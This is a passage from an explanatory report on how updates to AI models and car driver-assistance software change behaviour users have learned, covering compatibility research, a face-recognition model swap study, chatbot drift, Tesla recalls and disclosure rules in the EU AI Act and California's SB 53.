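where k is the number of options. When Sheng and Lu compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the new model lost 277 of 951 old successes. With ten options per question, the formula attributes about 157 of the 277 to luck. That may be too many, since it assumes that the two models guess independently and related models may share guesses. Users lose little from such flips in any case, because nobody can learn when to rely on a lucky guess.

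Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced the role of luck by asking each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and in physics it declined on more questions than it improved on. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse in law. A law student who upgraded because of the higher overall score would be in the same position as the doctor. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because its total number of declines was within the range Cacioli got by randomly swapping the version labels.

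For the Llama models, Cacioli also compared these results with those from asking each question once. Asking once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Sheng and Lu relied on single answers, so their results for individual questions are less certain than their totals suggest.

All of these models are much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots. Cacioli's example of a commercial model is GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023 in a study by Chen and colleagues. New errors can also appear when the language model stays the same but a developer replaces the search component that finds documents for it. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures these errors.

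### Ways to reduce new errors

Echterhoff and colleagues trained a "compatibility adapter", a small set of extra weights added to the new model for one task. When the adapted model gets the next piece of text wrong, training pulls it towards the old model's prediction, and otherwise towards the new model's.

The adapter worked best when the two versions were about equally good. Llama 1 and Llama 2 both scored about 73% on a test of choosing how a passage continues, yet Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 wrong on 10.3% of the questions. The adapter cut these new errors by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, so greater compatibility does not always reduce accuracy. It helped much less when the old model was weak. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it cut new errors on school mathematics by only 2%, and accuracy dropped by three percentage points.

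Preserving what a model already gets right can also make it worse at learning new things. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method for classifiers that learn new categories over time. The method keeps the model's decisions on the old categories clear-cut, but the model may then learn the new ones less well.

A developer could instead keep the old model running and send it the questions on which the new one seems most likely to have got worse. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the questions in three tests. The best result came from an update to Google's Gemma, where the method repaired 5 of 17 new errors on programming problems and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. With Llama 3.1 it repaired 8 of 26, but the old model failed 8 other problems that the new one had solved, so there was no net gain. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning signals used to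 select questions after seeing the results, while a developer would have to choose them in advance.

### When it is better to teach users

An update with a low compatibility score can still be better than keeping the old behaviour. In the example with 1,000 patients, the doctor originally had to check 800 predictions. All of the new version's errors are among the 200 elderly patients, so if someone tells her this, she can check those 200 and accept the other 800. She would still catch every error, with 600 fewer checks than if the developer had kept the old pattern of errors to avoid confusing her.

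This works because "elderly patients" is a rule a doctor can remember. Bansal and colleagues point out that many updates change a model's errors in ways that nobody can summarise for a user, and that frequent updates would require repeated retraining. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends explaining the changes to users once further compatibility would reduce accuracy too much. Lower accuracy affects every future case, whereas each user has to learn about an update only once. Teaching therefore makes most sense when the improvement is large, updates are rare and users rely on the system often. New users also gain nothing from compatibility with a version they never used.

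The old behaviour may not be worth keeping either. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could carry over an old model's biases, which they did not test for. They also argue that when a new model can't give a right answer, it should at least repeat the old model's wrong one, because users may have found ways to cope with familiar mistakes. That is reasonable for a harmless quirk users have learned to work around, but not for an error they have never noticed.

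Even a perfectly compatible update leaves users with something to learn. The players who kept pressing "compute" for large blue squares did no worse than before, but they didn't benefit from the improvement. People underuse a chatbot in the same way when they keep an old opinion of it. A compatibility score based on right and wrong answers can also fail to reflect changes in what an output means. *Is a score enough?* describes a hypothetical breast-cancer system that rates scans from 0 to 5 and becomes less cautious after an update. A radiologist may not know that a scan now rated 2 would previously have been rated 3.

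Users who are not told about an update may not become more careful. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) adds that users may defer to a new version simply because it is the latest. Comparing the old and new models case by case could help a developer decide what to tell users.

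None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions after a compatible update than after an incompatible one that has been explained to them. Researchers could test this in the Marvin game by adding a group of players who receive the incompatible update and a sentence describing the new errors.

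## A face-recognition model replaced without telling its users

Unlike the players in the Marvin game, most people who use AI don't learn the right answer after every decision, so they would have to notice an unannounced update from the output alone.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can do this. They copied the search page of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in photographs from the American Civil War. A user submits a portrait of an unknown soldier, a face-recognition model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides whether any of them is the same man. The researchers compared Microsoft models from 2017 and 2021. For the 20 portraits in the study, the old model returned an average of 378 results per portrait, and the new one returned 20.

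### Guessing that the model had changed

For the first study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited 252 people online, most of whom had probably never done this kind of search. Each did eight searches, and the software randomly chose the old or the new model for each one without showing which. From the second search on, participants also judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. The screen showed them how long each search had taken, how many results it had returned and how accurate they had rated it.

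Participants were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons. They were right 56.98% of the time when the model had changed and 38.38% of the time when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues take this to mean that people are better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing has changed.

A simpler explanation is that people tended to answer "changed" whatever had happened. Someone who says "changed" at random 60% of the time will be right about 60% of the real changes and 40% of the other cases. These figures add up to 100%, and only some ability to detect changes would push the total higher. Participants said "changed" after 56.98% of real changes and after 61.62% of searches where the model had stayed the same. They were therefore right in 56.98% and 38.38% of these cases, which adds up to 95.36%. The shortfall from 100% is probably noise. The reported percentages also imply that the model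 changed in about 56% of comparisons, so a person who always answered "changed" would have been right more often than the average participant.

Participants had reasons to suspect a change even when the model was the same. Nearly every search used a different portrait, so the results looked different whichever model produced them. Participants were also asked about changes after every search, and being asked so often suggests that changes are common. One participant thought a new model was taking ethnic features into account when the model had not changed.

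The number of results on the screen was a good clue to which model was in use. The new model returned 35 results or fewer for 19 of the 20 portraits, and the old one returned more than 35 for 15 of them. Anyone who assumed that a longer list meant the old model would have identified the model in 85% of searches. They would have judged about three-quarters of pairs correctly, because being wrong about both searches in a pair also gives the right answer. But the difference in the number of results had no significant effect on people's answers. Neither did waiting time, although two of the four groups always waited longer for one of the models. Such a rule is easier to find with both models' results side by side than after a handful of searches.

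People relied on their own impressions of accuracy instead. Mohanty and colleagues write that people were more likely to say the model had changed when the difference between two ratings was larger. The coefficient they report is negative, which fits that description only if it is for predicting the answer "same".

### Better results from an unnoticed update

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
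| Model alone: average precision | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Model alone: recall | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy as rated by users (−100 to 100) | 18.32 | 33.62 |
| Users' precision | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| Users' recall | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Users' false positive rate | 25.40% | 27.5% |

Average precision is higher when correct matches appear nearer the top of the list. The model's recall is the share of correct matches that it returns. The users' precision is the share of the faces they accepted that were the same person, and their recall is the share of the correct matches in the list that they found. The false positive rate covers searches whose results contained no correct match.

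People rated the new model about 15 points higher without knowing which one they were using. Their ratings depended heavily on whether they thought they had found the person. Each face a participant judged to be another view of the same man was associated with a rating 23.5 points higher, and each "different person" judgment with a rating 7.1 points lower. That may explain how people could prefer the new model without noticing the switch. A 15-point difference shows up in an average over 2,016 searches, but two consecutive ratings can differ by more than that because one portrait had a match and the other did not.

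The users' recall rose by a statistically significant 6.6 percentage points, but the changes in precision and false positives were not significant. In one summary, Mohanty and colleagues report "no measurable improvement in performance", which contradicts their own recall result.

The benefit was probably larger than 6.6 points, because the users' recall leaves out any match that the model failed to return. For four of the 20 portraits, the old model returned no correct match, while the new one put a correct match first. Multiplying the model's recall by the users' recall gives a rough estimate of the share of all correct matches that people would find. This estimate rises from about 30% with the old model to 48% with the new one. The exact figures mean little, because they assume that people do equally well on every portrait. But leaving out the matches that only the new model found clearly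 understates its value.

With the new model, people also spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, scrolled through 11.6 fewer results, and had 46% higher odds of accepting a face as a match. Believing that the model had changed made much less difference. People who believed it scrolled through two more results but did not spend significantly more time or compare significantly more faces. Even the extra scrolling is doubtful (p = 0.048), because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

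People can therefore benefit from an update they haven't noticed, at least when the output shows the improvement. A correct face at the top of a short list is useful whatever the user believes about the model. Users get no such help when an update adds errors where they have stopped checking, as with the doctor's elderly patients.

### What regular users made of the new model

Civil War Photo Sleuth added the new model in April 2023 and kept the old one, with a button for switching between them. For their second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users of the site to investigate ten photographs each over two weeks, trying both models and keeping a diary. The users knew which model was new, but nobody had told them how it differed.

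They chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. The label "new" may have influenced them, but it can't be the whole explanation, since people in the first study also rated the new model higher without seeing any label. Several users were glad to have fewer results to look through. Others missed the long lists, and one said searching was more enjoyable when the right face might be far down the page. Each model sometimes found a match the other had missed, which was a good reason to use both.

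The users disagreed about how the models worked:

- **Faces:** One user thought that the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths. Another thought that the old one took in a wider range of features, from beards to foreheads.
- **Hair:** One user wrote that the new model looked at hairstyles first, another that it focused on facial hair. A third thought that large beards confused it less than they had confused the old model.
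- **Hats:** Two users suspected that the old model paid attention to soldiers' caps.
- **Writing:** One user concluded that the new model could read words written on the photographs.
- **Speed:** Two users found the old model slower, and another saw no difference. The two models took equally long to return results.

Some of these theories may be right. Microsoft designed the new model to handle masks and facial hair better, which fits the remark about beards. But each user had looked at only ten photographs of their own choosing, and a single striking result could support almost any theory. A wrong theory can also affect later searches. Someone who believes the model reads inscriptions may trust a match more because the photograph has a name on it. They could test this belief by covering the writing and searching again.

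The diaries show that experienced users who know about an update can still form a poor mental model of it. They don't show whether knowing about the update improved anyone's results, because Mohanty and colleagues recorded preferences and usefulness ratings but did not measure how many identifications were correct.

### Noticing that the explanations have changed

When an AI system gives reasons for its answers, users have another way to notice an update. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested this in three experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants judged 30 cases, deciding either whether a mushroom was poisonous or whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan. An AI model gave a prediction and highlighted the two features that most influenced it, such as the smooth cap and closely spaced gills of a mushroom it called poisonous.

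After 15 cases, Wang and Yin announced an update and gave each participant one of three new versions. All three made the same predictions the old model would have made. One version also kept the old explanations, one usually changed one of the two features in each explanation, and one nearly always changed both.

In one loan experiment, the old explanations used features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, and the new ones used sensible features such as income. In the other, the order was reversed. The table compares people whose explanations changed almost completely with people whose explanations stayed the same. Differences are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

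| | Mushrooms | Loans, more sensible reasons | Loans, less sensible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid participants | 361 | 394 | 412 |
| Perceived change in explanations | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.43) | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.69) | no reliable effect |
| Stated trust | no reliable effect | 0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
| Satisfaction | no reliable effect | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |
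| Agreement with the AI | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

Wang and Yin conclude that people can perceive such changes. That seems too strong, because the effects are small for people who knew about the update and then saw almost every explanation change. People who had learned how the old model worked noticed the most. Fewer than a third of participants in each experiment correctly answered all three questions about its rules at the halfway point, and the change they perceived was 0.98 in the first loan experiment and 0.48 in the second.

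People's satisfaction rose when the AI's explanations became more sensible and fell when they became less so, but their final answers agreed with the AI's about as often as before. This was reasonable, since the AI's predictions had not changed. The result doesn't show what people would do if the predictions and explanations changed together, as they often do in a real update.

People who perceived a larger change in the explanations also tended to think the AI had become more accurate, although nobody had told them which predictions were right. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect an update to be an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* describes a similar bias in people who correct a simulated agent and then assume their corrections helped.

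### Whether chatbot users would notice

There seems to be no experiment in which researchers replaced the model behind a chatbot and asked its users whether they had noticed. Wang and Yin warn against applying their results to other settings and mention chatbots as a case where explanations are hard to provide.

Users might notice a replaced chatbot more easily than a replaced face-recognition model, because a chatbot has a recognisable tone and its regular users have had months to get used to it. Mohanty and colleagues' participants had only eight searches. But they were comparing models released four years apart, and they had to consider after every search whether the model had been switched. An update to a chatbot used at work may be much smaller, and nobody asks its users about it.

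A study of image generators gives some support to the finding that people can benefit without noticing. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture by writing prompts for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without being told which. The DALL-E 3 users came closer to the picture. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of this improvement, and the other 49% came from the DALL-E 3 users writing different prompts.

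However, each participant used only one model, so nobody had old habits to give up. They also saw each result immediately and could win a bonus for a good one. A person who has used the same prompts for a year might keep them after a silent update and miss about half the benefit. Knowing about the change may help, since *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) suggests that people who chose to move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may have started experimenting again.

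Changes that users would struggle to see do occur in chatbots. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score the same political decisions twice a day through their ordinary chat windows. He found three changes in the services:

- **Mistral:** Its comments on presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its stated confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. The main visible sign was a renamed option.
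- **Claude Sonnet 5:** On six days it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were about 16% longer.
- **Claude Opus 5:** On five days it gave more neutral scores. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14% of the presidential actions as having no material effect, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Nothing in the interface or in its answers about itself indicated a change.

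A regular Mistral user might well have noticed that its comments had become three times as long. Someone who asked Opus 5 different questions each day would have found its change almost impossible to see. Vasilyev found it only by comparing thousands of answers to repeated questions, and he doesn't know what caused it.

People also think that chatbots have got worse when nothing has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It included only models with fixed versions. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose among people who kept voting, so new, stricter voters can't fully explain the increase. Controlling for the type and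 difficulty of the prompt barely reduced the increase, although harder questions might explain some of it.

Complaints are therefore weak evidence that users have detected an update. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) collects Reddit posts written after OpenAI releases, including complaints that ChatGPT had lost its depth or ignored the user's choice of model. Some of these people may have noticed a real change, but others may have come to expect more, or have read about the release before they saw any difference. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check whether users whose model had changed reported a change more often than users whose model had stayed the same.

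The voters were more consistent when they compared two answers side by side. In 2024, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend up or down. A chatbot user rarely has the old model's answer to compare with the new one, so they have to rely on memory.

Software can detect differences that people would probably miss. The test in *Forty Questions* (2026) correctly identified all ten code-named models from their one-word answers to more than 90 questions. The test needs a record of how each candidate model answers, which few users have. A switch in the middle of a conversation may also be harder to detect. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model continuing another model's conversation picks up the earlier model's style, and detectors then mistake it for that model, as a person reading the chat could easily do too.

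## Drivers whose cars change through software updates

Carmakers also replace software that people have already learned to use. In an over-the-air update, a car downloads new software wirelessly and may then brake, steer or monitor its driver differently. Many updates affect driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping, which steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver remains responsible and has to take over when these systems fail. Drivers learn how the systems fail from a manual, a dealer or past experience, all of which may be based on the old software.

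Some updates change how a car drives. In 2023 Tesla recalled the test version of Full Self-Driving, its most advanced driver-assistance system, partly to change what cars do at yellow lights. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the new software accounts for how hard the car would have to brake and how long it would take to cross the junction. A driver used to the car stopping at a particular light might now find it driving through.

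### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall of 2,031,220 cars over Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, changed how the cars monitor their drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had been investigating since August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. Tesla recalled the cars without agreeing with NHTSA's analysis, though it acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

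Not Tesla App's *Update 2023.44.30* reproduces the release notes for the first version of the update, which describe four changes:

- **Alerts:** In the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings to pay attention became larger and moved to a more prominent place on the touchscreen.
- **Switching on:** Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one press of the stalk instead of two.
- **Attention checks:** The checks became stricter when a car using Autosteer away from highways approached traffic lights or stop signs.
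- **Suspension:** Drivers who used Autosteer improperly would lose it for a week.

According to Tesla's notes, as quoted in CarExpert's *New Tesla update cracks down on Autopilot misuse*, taking over from the system does not count as improper use. A driver who missed that line might have hesitated to brake for fear of a suspension.

The first cars received the update around 12 December 2023. Tesla published a web page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, with instructions for checking a car's software version on its touchscreen. Tesla planned to start mailing letters to owners on 10 February 2024, so an owner who relied on the letter could have driven a changed car for two months before hearing about it. Cars with older hardware or no cabin camera got the update later, so their owners could read about changes that their cars did not yet have.

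By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many owners read or understood the release notes.

The rollout also gave some owners a misleading picture of the recall. *Tesla OTA Update Is Breaking Autopilot Computer, Owners Report* (Gilboy, 2024) collected accounts from owners whose update had failed or whose Autopilot had stopped working. The accounts were mostly Reddit posts, so they can't show how common the problem was. Such owners could easily have concluded that the recall had removed Autopilot, although Tesla said on its web page that it had not.

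In April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and early results from the agency's own tests. The 20 crashes it lists can't show whether misuse became less common without figures for how far people drove with Autosteer before and after the update. Tesla had told NHTSA that part of the update required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse that part. Two cars with the same software version could therefore behave differently, which matters to anyone who borrows one.

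Carmakers also change driver-assistance systems without a recall. Tesla issued six updates to Smart Summon, which moves a car by remote control, while NHTSA was investigating it. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the updates helped cars better detect obstacles and camera blockages and respond to moving objects such as gates. NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2026. Electrek reports that the agency said incidents were few and minor but did not rule out a defect. An owner who had given up on Smart Summon after it failed at a gate would not have received a recall letter that might have prompted another try.

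### What drivers learn from trying an updated system

Jimin Kim's 2024 University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, examined how well drivers understood updated advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) and how confident they were in that understanding. Drivers who had tried a system that warns of a collision or intervenes to prevent one were more confident than those who hadn't, but did not understand it better. For systems that help control the car, drivers with experience of the system understood it better but were not necessarily more confident.

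A likely reason is that drivers can watch a control system work throughout a trip, while a collision warning stays silent on most trips. Someone who has heard the warning once knows what it sounds like, but not which hazards it will miss. Kim's findings fit this explanation but do not establish it.

Kim also found that drivers understood a new system better where it shared features with one they already knew, and had difficulty where the two were inconsistent. Similarly, players in the Marvin game did worse when an update moved the AI's errors to new objects. Tesla's optional single press could cause the same difficulty for someone used to pressing twice.

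Carmakers can't explain every small change, so they need a way to decide which updates drivers should learn about. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2023), in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, propose treating a system's components and its driver as a network, then measuring how the connections change. They demonstrate the method on an adaptive cruise control system before and after an update. It has not yet been shown that a larger change in the network means more confusion for drivers. A small change in which vehicles the car detects could matter more than a complicated new display.

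### Six months with adaptive cruise control

Drivers can have large gaps in their knowledge of a system even after using it for months. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety co-sponsored the study, and 37 participants stayed for the full six months.

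The owners took the same test six times. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic situations in which they had to predict what the car would do. Eight of the 23 items covered what the system does, and 15 covered its limits, such as failing to detect a motorcycle that is not in the centre of the lane. The owners also rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers on a four-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings to percentages.

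| Week | What the system does | Its limits | Whole test | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% |

Owners knew what the system does almost from the start, but they knew much less about its limits. On the questions about limits, a person who guessed every true-or-false answer and got all three situations wrong would average 40%. Nearly all the improvement on these questions came in the first four weeks, while confidence kept rising for six months. The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the improvement on limits fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

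At the end, Carney and colleagues sorted the owners into four groups by score and confidence. The largest group, with 12 people, was confident but averaged only 67% on the test. Both low-scoring groups had done better in the first week than in the last. Some apparent decline would occur by chance, because the researchers formed the groups from the final scores, which put people who happened to do badly on the last test into the low-scoring groups. The decline therefore may not mean that use had made their understanding worse.

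After six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator where the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car drifting towards the edge of the lane. Carney and colleagues compared them with two groups from an earlier study, one with extensive training and one with almost none. The owners' test scores fell between those of the two groups. The extensively trained drivers reacted significantly faster than the owners to the motorcycle, but not to the other two hazards.

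A short, thorough introduction may therefore teach more than six months of use. The evidence is not conclusive, because the earlier study also screened people before placing them in the two groups, so training may not explain the whole difference. The owners also took no simulator test at the beginning, so it is unclear whether six months of driving made them faster.

Drivers learn mainly about the situations they meet while using a system. In an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues, cited by Carney and colleagues, 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times. Their learning levelled off after about 115 miles, and they seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered. The same is probably true after an update. An owner will soon notice a new way to switch the system on, but may not discover that it now misses certain vehicles until one is in the car's path.

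The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that training improved drivers' knowledge, but it found no evidence that any type of training significantly improved their decisions about switching a system off where it would not work reliably.

The content of the training also matters. A review by Minnesota's transport department, MnDOT (2024), summarises an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which some drivers received information that emphasised what a system could do. These drivers expected the system to work in many situations where it would not, and most of the differences between them and other drivers remained after a short drive in the car.

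### Owners who do not know what their cars have

Many owners do not know that their car has a particular system, so they never start learning its limits. *Do I have it?*, a Delft University of Technology study by Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from 2021 or later. Every model included came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard, according to the manufacturer. Yet 17.1% of owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. About three-quarters were very or fully confident in their answers, and they were slightly more confident about lane keeping, which they more often got wrong.

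Owners who were confident and right often said they had used the feature. Those who were confident and wrong were less likely to mention using it or hearing about it from a dealer. Owners who were unsure and wrong commonly said they had never tried the feature or had received no information about it. Wrongly believing that a car lacks a feature is a false "cannot", like the belief that ChatGPT can't search the web.

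Every car in the survey should have had both features, so the survey could not detect the more dangerous error of believing that a car has a feature it lacks. Mohammad and colleagues also relied on a published list of standard equipment instead of checking individual cars, so a few of the "wrong" answers may have been right. But people who join online survey panels are probably more comfortable with technology than most owners, which would make error rates among all owners higher than the survey found.

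These owners were wrong about features their cars should have had when new. A feature that arrives later by update may be even easier to miss because no salesperson is there to demonstrate it, although sellers often explain little anyway. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers online for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Fewer than one in six buyers said the seller had told them what adaptive cruise control or lane centring needed to work, or when it might not work as expected. Almost three-quarters had tried to learn about their adaptive cruise control, mostly by driving with it or reading the manual.

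People who bought their cars new rated their own understanding higher than people who bought used ones, but Mason and colleagues found no such difference when they tested both groups. Used cars make up about 70% of American car sales. Their buyers may have the original manual, but they did not own the car when the release notes for earlier updates came out. Renters and borrowers have even less information. Most renters and borrowers whose car had these systems used them, but most did not read about them in the manual.

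In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen found that most Tesla drivers checked several sources of information, but not the owner's manual, when their car received new software. This habit may be less common among owners of other makes, who may be less interested in software.

### How cars differ from chatbots

When a car brakes without reason or drifts across a lane line, the driver sees and feels it at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Drivers should therefore notice frequent faults sooner than chatbot users do, but the first sign of a rare fault may be a crash.

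A driver-assistance system also has few functions. Carney and colleagues tested much of what a driver needs to know about adaptive cruise control with 23 questions, and Tesla described the first version of its recall update in four short points. A chatbot developer can't list every task that people use its product for, let alone state how a new model will change each one. Drivers had difficulty even with so few functions, which suggests that chatbot users will miss much more, but the studies of drivers can't show how much.

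NHTSA can order a recall when a car has a safety defect. Even a voluntary recall, such as Tesla's, creates a public record of what was wrong, which cars it affected and how many have the new software. Chatbot updates usually have no comparable record, and their developers have different legal duties. But recalls can be slow, and the Autopilot recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation. The agency was still examining Full Self-Driving in March 2026, when it moved an inquiry covering about 3.2 million cars to the stage that typically precedes a recall.

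Advice to "try it and see" suits chatbots much better than cars. Chatbot users can usually test a new model on questions with known answers and lose only a little time if it fails, but a driver can't safely find out on a public road whether the car now brakes for a motorcycle. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, the AAA Foundation used a simulator to expose 16 new users to such situations, and warned that the same exposure might not be practical or safe in real traffic.

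## Laws that require capability statements to be kept current

Drivers can't safely test an updated car, and chatbot users often can't tell that anything has changed, so both depend on what the developer discloses. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) policy on medical devices require or advise AI developers to keep some of these disclosures current.

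| Rule | What triggers an update | Who receives it | How soon | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Any change that makes the documents out of date | Companies building on the model, and regulators on request | No deadline in the Act | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | A new version that makes the instructions incorrect | Organisations that use the system | With the system | Similar fines |
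| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public | By the day of release | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| FDA change plans | A planned change to the device | Users of the device | As the plan specifies | Seizure or a court order |

### What the EU requires

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. Developers must keep an up-to-date technical file that regulators can ask to see. They must also keep up-to-date documentation that gives companies wanting to build the model into their own products a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on such a model can therefore expect current information from the developer. The bank's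 customers can't, because the only document that Article 53 requires developers to publish is a summary of the training content.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the technical file must include the model's intended tasks, release date, size and types of input. An update could make the model worse at a particular task without changing any of these. The file must also include the results of the developer's own evaluations. These are more likely to reveal such a change, but only regulators can demand to see them.

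Article 53 sets no deadline for revising either set of documents. Developers can show they comply by following the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, which commits them to keeping the documentation up to date and to answering, normally within 14 days, requests for more information from companies building on the model. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the EU classes the model as a systemic risk.

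These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). It can also fine them for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 13, the provider must supply correct and clear instructions for use, including the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and any changes the provider planned in advance. A provider that released a less accurate version with the old accuracy figure would presumably break this rule. The EU has postponed the rule until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the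 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The instructions go to organisations that use the system professionally, not to the people it assesses.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, an ordinary chatbot user must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI, but the developer doesn't have to tell them what it can do or when it changes. A 2019 EU consumer directive on digital services goes a little further, requiring traders to inform consumers clearly about changes beyond those needed to keep a service in line with the contract. If such a change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, the trader must give advance notice and the consumer can usually cancel. Replacing the model behind a chatbot could well count as such a change, but the directive doesn't require the trader to list the tasks at which the new model does worse.

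### What counts as a substantial change in California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by whether it is the most capable model available.

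The report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of "catastrophic" risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. The report doesn't have to state how often the model makes mistakes in spreadsheets or legal research, so even a fully up-to-date report could leave most users with the wrong idea of when to trust the model.

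SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". The opening summary of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions an earlier state law on training data that also applies to a "substantial modification" of an AI system. That law defines the term as an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including through retraining. A court might find this definition helpful, but it doesn't formally apply to SB 53.

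Developers therefore have to decide for themselves which updates need a report. Retraining that gives a frontier model a dangerous new ability would almost certainly need one. Several changes described earlier probably would not:

- **Tools:** OpenAI opened web search to all ChatGPT users and later stopped some companies' staff from creating custom GPTs. Both changes affected the product around the model.
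- **Instructions:** Anthropic edits Claude's system prompts without retraining the model.
- **Settings:** A developer could lower the default amount of reasoning and make answers less reliable with exactly the same model.

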